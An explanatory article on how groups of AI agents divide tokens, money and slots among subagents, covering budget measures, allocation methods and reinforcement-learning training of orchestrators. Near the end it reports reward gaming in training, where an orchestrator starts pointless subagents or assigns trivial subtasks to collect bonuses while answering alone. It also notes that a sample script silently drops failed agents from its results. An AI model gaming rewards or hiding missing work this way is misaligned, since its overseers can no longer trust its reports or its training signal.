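# How groups of AI agents divide scarce resources among their own members

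## What AI agents share and how the shares are measured

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Developers increasingly run agents in groups. An orchestrator, which can be one of the agents or an ordinary program, decides which members work, what they work on, and how much of each resource they get. A subagent is a member that an orchestrator starts for one part of a task.

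The members of a group share text, money, time and processing power, and there is rarely enough for everything that every member could use. Each group therefore needs an allocation rule, which is anything that maps the state of the group to each member's share. A programmer can write the rule by hand, training can produce it, or a language model can apply it after reading instructions in ordinary English. Most allocation rules give less to members that look less useful, which is often the reason for having a rule. This raises the questions of whether allocation rules, especially learned ones, drift toward dropping the lowest-rated members even when the group would do better to keep them, and which constraints on that drift can be stated precisely enough to test.

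### A token budget in one run

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system that answers research questions. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers charge by the token.) The lead agent then starts several subagents and gives each an objective, an output format and boundaries. Each subagent searches the web in its own context window and returns its findings. The lead agent reads them, starts more subagents if it finds gaps, and finally passes everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

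In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic then wrote an allocation rule into the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, so an agent with a smaller token allowance will probably find less.

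Those numbers are advice to a model, whereas a hard budget is enforced. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One setting makes all the subagents draw on a single pool of, for instance, 100,000 tokens. In the example, a subagent reports 15,000 tokens used, which leaves 5,000 and triggers a warning. The parent agent hands out the final subtask anyway, the pool runs out, and Codex aborts the turn. The last subagent loses out because it came last, regardless of its quality.

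Suppose a user gives a research group 100,000 tokens. The lead agent uses 20,000 to plan and to read results, which leaves 80,000 for four searchers. Searcher A starts first, searches at length through company filings and uses 50,000. B uses 20,000 and C uses 10,000. D, which was assigned the trade journals, never starts because no tokens are left.

### How large the groups are

Four searchers is a small group by the standards of late 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, began with 100 subagents in a product that its *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* described as a self-designing organisation with bosses and employees. The company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* dates the launch to January 27, 2026, and the increase to 300 simultaneous subagents to April 20. Over the same three months, the number of coordinated steps in a task rose from 1,500 to 4,000, according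 to Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* still gives the limit as 300, with the newer Kimi K3 as the underlying model.

Coding tools now run many agents together too. Google (2026) reported on May 19 that 93 subagents had built a working operating system from a single prompt. The run took 15,314 model calls and more than 2.6 billion tokens, and would have cost $916.92 at list prices. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* dates the feature's first release to May 28, 2026. Google has since added a preview of a swarm mode alongside its Gemini 4 Carbon model. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier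 checks their work.

The maximum number of agents that can run at once differs by a factor of fifty between Codex, as described in OpenAI's manual *Subagents*, and Moonshot's product. The limits in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* and in the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, fall between these two.

| Tool | Developer | Agents at once | Other figures |
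|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Agent Swarm | Moonshot AI | up to 300 | over 4,000 tool calls per task |
| Claude Code workflows | Anthropic | 16 by default, adjustable up to 256 | at most 1,000 agents per run |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw | 8 per session by default, 32 in a swarm group | extra ordinary runs wait in a queue |
| Codex | OpenAI | 6 by default | one level of nesting by default |

Everyday groups are smaller than the maximum sizes allowed. Claude Code's default guideline on most plans is fewer than ten agents per workflow, and a warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to exceed 1.5 million tokens.

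### What runs short

AI agents share resources such as tokens and money. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the token as an input to production, a currency, and the unit for measuring the size of a job. To show how demand has grown, the paper cites weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, which rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

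Tokens and money do not always run out together. Codex counts cached input, text that the model has already processed, in full against the token budget, although OpenAI charges 90% less for it. A subagent that keeps rereading the same files can therefore exhaust the group's token pool while costing little. Subscription plans add a third limit, a usage quota. In *Two Hours of Carbon*, paddo (2026) ran four coding sessions in parallel on a $99.99 Google plan from 9:04 a.m. until 11:08, when the quota ran out and every session stopped. Thirteen runs had finished, and four broke off in the middle of a fix.

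Places in the group can be scarce even when money is plentiful. If a tool runs six agents at a time, a seventh needs another agent's slot. The agents also depend on processors and memory, since, as He and colleagues point out, every token takes graphics chips, memory, electricity and time to produce. A computer's own processors matter too, and Claude Code lowers its default of 16 agents on machines with few processors.

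Space in the orchestrator's context is easier to overlook, but a subagent that returns a long report takes up space that the others also need. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a coding session with four subagents in which the orchestrator suggested checking on their progress. The tool for doing so pulled in a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, and did the same on a second check. The group pays for such tokens once, but the text stays in the orchestrator's context and competes for attention on every later turn. The orchestrator judged the two checks more wasteful than the duplicated work of all four subagents. The transcript dumps did happen, but Garg had no per-call accounts to confirm this ranking and treats it as a hypothesis.

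Finally, agents divide the work itself. A subagent inside one company's coding tool gains nothing from being busy, but assignments become scarce when different owners supply the agents and earn a fee for each task. Selection can also come after the work. In the tournament pattern in Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, several agents attempt the same task in different ways, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one wins. Only one agent supplies the answer, even if they all had equal budgets.

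### Ways of losing out

The mildest way for an agent to lose out is to get a smaller budget, as when C gets 10,000 tokens and A gets 50,000. An agent may also have to wait longer. OpenClaw accepts runs beyond its limit and queues them until a slot comes free. In Claude Code, agents that reach the user's usage limit can wait for it to reset, and no new agents start in the meantime. A run pauses at most twice, so an agent that reaches the limit a third time fails.

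Some agents are never called. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delegates a task to a subagent when the task matches the subagent's written description. A capable subagent whose description matches no task therefore stays idle run after run. This is usually called starvation, as is waiting indefinitely while other agents are served.

A group can also remove a member entirely. In Google's operating-system project, a recurring check looked at the progress files that subagents contributed to. If a file had gone too long without an update, a supervising agent terminated the subagent and started a replacement. Removal is not always the result of a poor rating. The same project retired its orchestrator once it had started a set number of subagents and written its state into files for a successor.

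An orchestrator can call a member with a zero share again later, but a removed member has to be rebuilt, which is possible only if someone kept its instructions. Whether a software agent has been removed also depends on what counts as the member. When an agent stalls in Claude Code, the tool restarts it from the same prompt but without the transcript of the earlier attempt, so it keeps its role but loses its working memory. After six stalled attempts the agent fails permanently, and if it was one of several running in parallel, the run continues with an empty value in place of its result. Anthropic's sample script then filters out the empty values, so the list it returns doesn't show that an agent is missing.

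### What "low value" means

Every allocation rule uses an estimate of a member's value because the true value is unavailable. A "low-value" member is therefore always one whose estimated value is low.

One common estimate is past success, such as the proportion of earlier tasks that a member completed. This requires a record, which D in the research group lacks and will not gain unless the orchestrator starts it. Past success is also hard to attribute when a group delivers one joint answer. Working out what each member contributed to such an answer is called credit assignment.

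Price is easier to read, but it can be misleading. Gemini 4 Carbon and its predecessor Argon cost the same per token, as paddo notes, but Carbon uses more tokens. An orchestrator that compared only their prices per token would miss the difference in what a finished task costs.

Other rules use an agent's profile or label. OpenAI requires every custom agent in Codex to have a description of when to use it. The description records what its writer expected of the agent, perhaps before the agent had done anything. Reputation instead combines ratings that many users or fellow agents have given over time. A group that has never worked with an agent can use its reputation, but any unfairness in the ratings will affect that group's decisions too.

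Some rules that look purely technical also rely on estimates. Claude Code treats an agent as stalled when no output arrives within a set time. Anthropic advises users to lengthen that time if an agent's work keeps it silent for that long. Unless they do, the tool cannot distinguish an agent that is thinking from one that is stuck, and it restarts both.

### Measuring the shares

Anyone with a record of what happened can add up each member's share. Zhang calls this record the orchestration trace. It is a time-ordered graph of which agents the orchestrator started, what it delegated to them, which messages and tool calls followed, what came back, and when the work stopped.

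The Gini coefficient condenses all the shares into one number for inequality. It is 0 when they are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. To calculate it, take the difference between every pair of members, add the differences up, and divide by the square of the number of members times the average share:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (n² × average share)

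The four searchers used 50,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 tokens. In thousands, the six differences between pairs are 30, 40, 50, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 160. The average share is 20, so the divisor is 16 × 20 = 320 and G is 0.5. If A had taken all 80,000 tokens, G would have been 0.75, the maximum for four members. For n members the maximum is 1 − 1/n, or about 0.997 for a swarm of 300, so comparing coefficients from groups of very different sizes requires care.

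A Gini coefficient doesn't show whether any member received nothing. Shares of 58, 9, 8 and 5 thousand tokens also give 0.5, though everybody in that group worked. The smallest share distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first case and 5,000 in this one. A max-min rule makes the smallest share as large as possible. If four searchers have 80,000 tokens and no other differences, it gives them 20,000 each. If D's subtask needs only 5,000, a sensible version of the rule gives D that amount and each of the others 25,000. Neither the Gini coefficient nor the smallest share shows whether the division was good, since A's trail through the filings may have justified every token spent on it.

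The third measure is the proportion of members that receive no calls, here one in four. It requires a list of members that exists independently of the calls. In Codex and Claude Code, the agents that a user has defined in advance form such a list. A swarm that creates subagents on demand has no such list, because each subagent exists only once it is given work, so an analyst would have to count kinds of agent or kinds of subtask instead. The result also depends on the period measured, since a specialist that receives no calls in one run may be essential in the next.

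All three measures can make a group look fairer when its worst-off member is removed. If D is removed and the other members keep their shares of 50,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tokens, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.33, the smallest share rises from zero to 10,000 tokens, and the proportion of members without a call drops from a quarter to zero. To detect the removal, an analyst has to keep the original list of members and continue to count D's share as zero.

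## Dividing a fixed budget among agents by calculation

The lead agent in the research group divided 80,000 tokens among four searchers, but it could have given them all to one. Many published comparisons don't test that option, because their single agent used far fewer tokens than the team. The team's advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens alone. Two experiments from 2026 control for the budget.

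### One agent or several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Their April study tested four models from three families on questions that require several linked facts. In the main type of team, a planner broke the question into steps, workers completed the steps in order with equal shares of the budget, and another agent assembled the answer. In other teams, agents worked on subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered separately and let a judge choose.

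With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating teams averaged 37% correct and single agents 29%. With 500, single agents averaged 39%, debating teams 38% and step-by-step teams just under 38%. Tran and Kiela conclude that at every budget above the smallest, the single agent came first or was statistically level with the best team. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this conclusion less well. On one of the two question sets, its step-by-step team scored 66% and its single agent 60%. But a single Gemini call tends to show much less thinking than its budget allows, and several calls together show more, so an equal limit did not guarantee equal thinking.

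Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that team members pass on. The members write M from C, so M cannot hold more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

If a single agent makes perfect use of its context, its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's, because it could write the team's messages to itself and answer from those. Real models overlook things in long or noisy text, so a team whose members each read a small part can match or beat a single agent. The argument also doesn't apply to the research group if the company filings and the trade journals would not fit together in one context window.

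*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. All of them ran on the same small model, whose weights stayed unchanged ("frozen") while an automated search improved the prompts. The search used the same total number of model calls for the single agent as for the team. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team then completed 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, although the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. The search had reduced the planner's and critic's prompts to nothing, but the two roles still ran 537 and 163 times, with little effect on what the executor did. The team could have dropped both roles without loss. However, because all three roles used the same model, the planner had no ability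 that the executor lacked, and a team of different models could do better.

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) calculate when a team should outperform a single agent. In their main model, agents answer a yes-or-no question and send their votes up a tree, where each node passes on the majority view of the few agents below it. Messages lose some information, agents built on the same model make the same mistakes, and the context window limits how many messages a node can read.

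An agent with x tokens has an edge over guessing that grows as x^β. If N agents share a budget B, each one's edge is proportional to (B/N)^β, and voting amplifies it by N^s. Leaving aside the tokens that the messages cost, the group's edge is proportional to

B^β × N^(s − β)

This grows with the number of agents only if s is larger than β. Suppose each node reads three votes. If errors are independent and messages are perfect, each layer of voting multiplies a small edge by 1.5, and s is about 0.37. If the correlation between errors is 0.3 and messages lose a tenth of the signal, the multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3) = 1.215, and s falls to 0.18. The team then wins only if doubling one agent's tokens would raise that agent's edge by less than 13%. If messages are worse still, the multiplier drops below 1, and each added layer moves the group closer to random guessing. Liu and colleagues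 checked the thresholds in simulations that share the theory's assumptions, so the exponents for real groups still need measuring.

Some work can be divided among agents with little loss. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and their own virtual machines, and let them decide where to look. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter accepted only flaws that were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents searched sections of code that Anthropic had assigned to them.

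With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so much of the swarm's lead came from its freedom to choose where to use its tokens. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common. Both methods used many agents, so we can't tell from the experiment what one agent would have found with 27 million tokens.

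### The best split

The best split of a budget depends on how much value each agent would add with more tokens. Suppose three agents deliver separate results, and an agent given b thousand tokens produces a value of v·ln(1 + b), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra token adds value, but less than the one before it. The strong agent has v = 6, the middle one v = 3 and the weak one v = 1.

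For an agent that already has b thousand tokens, a little more is worth v/(1 + b) per thousand. If this figure is higher for one agent than for another, moving tokens to the first agent raises the total. At the split with the highest total, the figure must therefore be equal for all agents that receive anything. Call it λ. Then v/(1 + b) = λ, which rearranges to

b = v/λ − 1

The shares must also add up to the budget. With a budget of 9, that means 10/λ − 3 = 9, so λ is 0.83 and the agents get 6.2, 2.6 and 0.2. With a budget of 6, the formula would give the weak agent a negative share, so it gets nothing and the other two get 4.33 and 1.67.

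The changeover comes at a budget of 7, with 5 going to the strong agent and 2 to the middle agent. The next tokens are then worth exactly 1 per thousand to any of the three agents. At any budget of 7 or less, the strong and middle agents can use every token at least as well as the weak agent could, so the weak agent gets none, even though it would have produced something of value.

A group can also maximise the product of the three values. At a budget of 6, this gives each agent 2.

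| Budget | What the group maximises | Strong | Middle | Weak | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | sum | 6.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 15.87 |
| 7 | sum | 5 | 2 | 0 | 14.05 |
| 6 | sum | 4.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 12.99 |
| 6 | product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.99 |

The product is 6 × 3 × 1 × ln(1 + b₁) × ln(1 + b₂) × ln(1 + b₃). The weights multiply to 18 whatever the split, so they don't affect which split is best. The remaining factors use the same function for every agent, with diminishing returns, so equal shares maximise the product. A share of zero would make the whole product zero, so the weak agent always receives something, however small the budget. At a budget of 6, protecting the weak agent this way lowers total value by about 2 units, or 15%, whereas guaranteeing it 1,000 tokens and dividing the rest to maximise the sum would lower total value by about 0.5.

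Dropping the weak agent is correct only if its v really is 1. If its true v is 2, the best split of 6 would give it 0.64, but leaving it out loses less than 2% of the achievable total, because its first tokens are worth only a little more than the tokens they displace. If the agent is actually as good as the strong one, leaving it out loses 24%. Like searcher D, the agent would have no record from which anyone could detect either mistake.

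### Estimating what each share is worth

Real orchestrators have no value curves to start from. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses a language model to guess the curves and an ordinary program to divide the money among the phases of a job. Each phase acts as a member with its own budget. The main pipeline writes code in four phases: planning, breaking the problem down, implementing and refining.

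The inputs are the task, a description of the pipeline and a total budget. For each phase, a controller model estimates how many tokens would achieve about half of the phase's potential quality, how many would achieve about 90%, and how high its quality could go. ZEBRA converts the tokens to dollars and fits a curve:

f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx))

Here x is the money spent, a is the ceiling, and b, which earlier stood for a budget, now describes how quickly the phase approaches that ceiling. Dividing a limited budget among such curves is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable contents into a bag of limited size. The program tries different values of λ until the phases' shares add up to the budget, as in the example with three agents. Each phase then runs under its own spending cap.

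When ZEBRA maximises the sum, a phase gets nothing if a × b, the value of its first dollar, is below λ. The version that maximises a product doesn't protect every phase either, because a product protects weak members only if zero tokens mean zero value. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen didn't want an unfunded phase to make the product zero, so they gave each phase a starting quality of 1 − a. The factor for each phase is then 1 − a·e^(−bx), and a phase gets nothing if ab/(1 − a) is below the price. Dividing by 1 − a multiplies ab by ten for a phase with a ceiling of 0.9, but by only 1.1 for a phase with a ceiling of 0.1. This version therefore favours phases whose failure would ruin the job and skips those that matter little.

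Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested both versions on 150 programming tasks, with 15 runs of each. For comparison, they also had the same controller model divide the budget directly, without curves or a solver. With a budget of half what the pipeline spends when unconstrained, the product version kept 94.4% of the unconstrained score, the sum version kept 92.0%, and direct division kept 88.1%. With a budget of 80%, the sum version kept 98.1% and direct division kept 94.3%.

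The difference came from medium and hard tasks. When the model divided the money directly, it gave about half to refinement whatever the difficulty. ZEBRA gave refinement 30 to 45% on easy tasks and 60 to 66% on the others at the tighter budget. In another test, the controller received the fitted curves but had to divide the budget itself, and the score fell by more than 4 points. Language models seem to be better at judging what a phase needs than at calculating the split.

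Simple rules sometimes do as well. On a question-answering pipeline with three phases, ZEBRA kept 92.4% of the unconstrained score and the direct division kept 82.9%, but the difference between ZEBRA and an equal three-way split was not statistically significant. On the programming tasks, dividing the money in proportion to what each phase had spent in earlier unconstrained runs tied with the sum version and came close to the product version. Unlike ZEBRA, that rule needs a record of earlier runs.

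ZEBRA's estimates also cost money. At the tighter budget, the controller's call cost about a third as much as the budget itself, and the main results exclude this cost. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen charged the call to the same budget, ZEBRA kept a small lead on programming at 80% of unconstrained spending, but its lead on question answering at 50% was no longer significant. ZEBRA also fixes the division before the work starts, so a phase that proves harder than expected cannot get more of the budget.

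*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) examines the planning ability itself. A model is given a set of problems, each with a point value, and a token budget that is usually too small for all of them. Before solving any, it must decide which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The researchers score this plan against earlier records of whether the same model solved each problem and how many tokens it used. The scale runs from random choice to a planner with perfect knowledge of those records.

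Each plan gets two scores. Advisory scoring counts the tokens recorded for each attempted problem and limits only the total. Enforced scoring treats the model's allocation for each problem as binding. If a problem needs 5,000 tokens and the plan allots 4,900, the model earns no points and still loses the 4,900 tokens.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models on problems from mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge, and found large and uneven gaps between the models' plans and the best possible ones. Scores fell substantially when the allocations were enforced. Budgeting errors persisted even when the set contained only problems that the model had solved before, so the models misjudged how much of the budget problems would need as well as their own ability. Extended reasoning improved only some models' plans. The enforced score is probably too harsh for some real systems, because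 it compares the allocation with a recorded solution, and a model given its limit in advance might write a shorter one. Even so, an orchestrator that turns its own guesses into hard caps risks spending its budget on work that is cut off just before it is finished.

### Choosing the models and the layout

ZEBRA takes the pipeline and its models as given, but *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the budget to decide which models join the group. Its inputs are a task, a budget, a list of models with prices, and a ranking of the models by quality from a public leaderboard of chat models. BAMAS estimates the cost of one call to each model, then uses an integer programme, an optimisation in which the answers must be whole numbers, to choose how many copies of each model to use. The group must have at least two agents.

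The lowest-ranked model in this programme has a weight of 1, and each better model weighs more than all the lower-ranked models the budget could buy, so quality takes priority over numbers. Suppose a strong model costs 300 units and a cheap one 100. With a budget of 500, the strong model's weight is 6, and BAMAS picks one strong model and two cheap ones. With a budget of 600, it spends everything on two strong models. The larger budget removes the cheap models here, whereas in the example with three agents a larger budget brought the weak agent back into the group.

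A policy then picks one of four layouts for the agents. They can work one after another, work in parallel, revise their answers after a critic's comments, or follow a planner that directs them step by step. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns to repeat choices that earned a high reward. Correct answers earn a reward, with a bonus for unspent money, and exceeding the budget brings a heavy penalty.

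On school mathematics problems, BAMAS scored 95.3% at an average cost of 543 millionths of a dollar, while AutoGen, an established framework for agent teams, scored 95.4% at 1,425 millionths. On short programming tasks, BAMAS matched the best competing framework at 86% lower cost. It rarely exceeded its budget, and in the worst case did so on 30 of 1,000 tasks. The trained policy never chose the planner layout on any dataset or at any budget, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the layout's high cost and the damage a poor plan does.

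BAMAS depends entirely on the ranking. In *MeterRouter*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran BAMAS on five other test sets with three newer models, and it averaged 56.2% at about half a cent per question. A single agent using the mid-priced model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 62.5% at less than half the cost. BAMAS kept favouring the most expensive model, MiniMax-M3, which averaged only 53.4% on its own. The integer programme solved its problem correctly, but the values it was given for the members were wrong.

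### Spending step by step

MeterRouter, the system that Xu and colleagues developed, adds agents one at a time and checks the bill after each. It starts with a question, a budget in dollars, a list of roles and a pool of models with their prices. A small neural network then repeats the same steps:

1. It decides whether to stop or to add an agent.
2. It chooses the agent's role.
3. It chooses a model from those the remaining money can still pay for, after setting aside enough for any agent that must follow.
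4. It chooses which earlier agents' outputs the new agent will read, since reading costs money too.
5. The program converts the remaining money into a limit on the agent's output, runs the agent and subtracts what the call actually cost.

The last agent's output is the answer. Xu and colleagues trained the network in two stages. The network first imitated team layouts that had scored well for the resources they used at various budgets. It then built its own teams and learned from a reward that counted a correct answer as 1 and subtracted a penalty proportional to the share of the budget the team used.

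With a budget of five cents per question, MeterRouter averaged 66.7% correct and spent about a quarter of a cent per question. MasRouter, the most accurate competing system, averaged 66.8% at 5.5 times the cost. Without the second training stage, MeterRouter's accuracy fell to 57.3% at almost the same cost. At least 99.98% of questions stayed within budget. The few overruns occurred because the program estimates an input's length from its size in bytes, but each model counts tokens differently.

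How the network spent a larger budget depended on the questions. On competition mathematics, with at most four agents allowed, it used an average of 1.2 agents at half a cent and 3.1 at five cents. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it kept teams at about 1.4 agents and spent the extra money on a more expensive model. Prices also affected which models it chose. After training with varying prices, the network chose gpt-oss-120b as the first agent for 92% of the general-knowledge questions when the model cost a tenth of its normal price, and for none when it cost ten times the normal price.

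MeterRouter does less well when the budget is small. With a budget of half a cent, it averaged 61.4% for 0.20 cents per question. Giving the whole budget to a single gpt-oss-120b agent told to reason step by step worked better, averaging 63.0% for 0.18 cents. MeterRouter's training also requires questions whose answers a program can grade quickly, which the research group's report on a company would not provide.

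### Expensive planners and cheap workers

A simpler method is to choose each agent's model by its role. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives planning to expensive models and execution to cheap ones. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports on a test from July in which Cursor's swarm rebuilt the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had 835 pages of documentation but no access to the original code. Planners split the goal into pieces without writing any code, and each worker carried out one piece. Cursor scored the result on a large set of database queries withheld from the agents.

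After four hours, the four combinations of models had passed between 73% and 85% of the queries, and all of them later reached 100%. The most expensive combination cost almost eight times as much as the cheapest. All the figures come from Cursor, which sells the cheap worker model, Composer 2.5.

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
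| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* also cites Cursor's charts, which show that Opus 4.8 alone cost $5,153 and Fable 5 alone cost $20,057. Cursor graded those runs only informally.

In the cheapest combination, Opus 4.8 produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. The Composer workers cost $411 in total, while the workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373. Both the price and the number of tokens contributed to this gap, though The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to price. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run 2.6 billion. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the GPT-5.5 workers alone used at least 10 billion, nearly four times as many as the entire cheapest run. Replacing them with a cheaper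 model would not necessarily have cut the bill in proportion to the price.

Coordination affected the scores more than the choice of models did. Cursor ran the same four combinations on an older version of its swarm, where they scored between 11% and 77%. In the older Grok 4.5 run, agents made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts with one another before Cursor paused the run. Dividing the budget differently would not have prevented such problems as two planners unknowingly designing the same component, which could happen in the older version.

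The two runs with Composer workers also show why a separate budget for each role can mislead. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it planned with far fewer tokens, so its planning bill was slightly smaller. Its workers used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus 4.8, and the whole run cost $895 more.

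## Training an orchestrator to choose which agents work

ZEBRA and BAMAS depend on an estimate of each member's value. Reinforcement learning can replace that estimate with experience, as in the second stage of MeterRouter's training. In larger systems, reinforcement learning trains a language model to decide how many subagents to start and what tasks to give them.

Language models don't seem to learn to delegate well from their usual training. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gave models long documents and let them hand parts to subagents. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a smaller Qwen model delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document themselves, even when it exceeded their context limit, and sometimes they passed the original question to subagents unchanged. Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K2.6 to direct swarms of agents in its own product, so the skill may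 not transfer well to other tools.

Training can determine whether subagents help a model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tested the model Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp with and without subagents. Before they trained it to delegate, it scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. Afterwards, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents.

### From one run to an update

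At each step, the orchestrator observes the state of the group and chooses an action. For a language model, the state is mostly the text in its context: the question, the tasks it has assigned and the reports it has received. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, formally defines one possible action as starting a subagent and specifying its configuration. Subagents can differ in their roles, underlying models, tools and local contexts.

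Zhang divides an orchestrator's decisions into five: when to start a subagent, which agent to delegate to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. In a collection of works up to May 4, 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

Few systems leave every choice to the orchestrator. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026) gave its orchestrator one tool that creates a subagent from a name and a written role, and another that assigns a task to a subagent. Neither tool has a field for a budget. In the team's tests, every subagent was limited to 100 steps on the public search benchmarks and 50 on an internal one. The orchestrator could therefore influence a subagent's share only through the tasks it assigned.

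When the run ends, a program computes the reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kimi's training compares the rewards from several attempts at the same problem. If the orchestrator succeeds once in four attempts, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. Training makes everything the orchestrator wrote in the successful attempt more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and everything it wrote in the other three less likely, in proportion to 0.25. To keep any one update from changing the model too much, the method ignores tokens whose probability has already moved too far since the attempt and penalises drift.

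The update doesn't distinguish between good and bad decisions within an attempt. If a successful attempt included a search that found nothing, training reinforces the decision to start that search too.

### Kimi K2.5's frozen subagents

The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved earlier in training. The update treats a subagent's report as outside information, much like a web page the orchestrator has read.

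The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. First, whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents worked well, so the final reward is a poor guide for training them. Second, training the orchestrator and subagents together is unstable, because the orchestrator would have to learn to direct subagents whose behaviour kept changing. To save computation, the team started with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

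The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The performance term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The parallelism term, r_parallel, rewards starting subagents, and the completion term, r_finish, rewards the proportion of assigned subtasks that subagents finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

The extra terms are there to keep the orchestrator delegating while it learns to do it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it answers 60% of questions correctly on its own but only 50% with subagents, because it can't yet write good assignments. If the reward depends only on the answer, training favours working alone, and the orchestrator gives up delegation too early. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. In Moonshot AI's later, less technical account, serial collapse means handing everything to a single subagent, which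 would also be an extreme form of concentration.

A bonus of 0.2 for starting subagents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for working alone. But the orchestrator can now average 0.8 by starting a few pointless subagents, ignoring them, and answering by itself. Moonshot AI calls this spurious parallelism or fake parallelism. If completed subtasks earn up to another 0.2, real delegation averages 0.9, while starting pointless subagents that never finish still averages 0.8.

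The completion term also has a weakness, since a subagent can finish a task that was useless from the start. An orchestrator that handed out trivial subtasks and answered alone would collect both bonuses and average 1.0. Fading the weights removes this incentive, so by the end of training, using a subagent raises the reward only if it improves the result.

The Kimi Team also limits the length of a run, measured in critical steps. In each stage of a run, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

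critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator of the research group takes one step to start four searchers, which take 50, 20, 10 and 20 steps. The run has 101 steps in total but only 51 critical steps, the orchestrator's one plus the slowest searcher's 50. If two searchers split the longest job into 25 steps each, the total stays at 101 but the critical steps fall to 26. Minimizing critical steps therefore favors even workloads, although the aim is speed, not fairness. The measure does less to prevent waste, since five more searchers with 20 steps each would nearly double the total without adding any critical steps.

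The team wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel. As training progressed, its accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rose.

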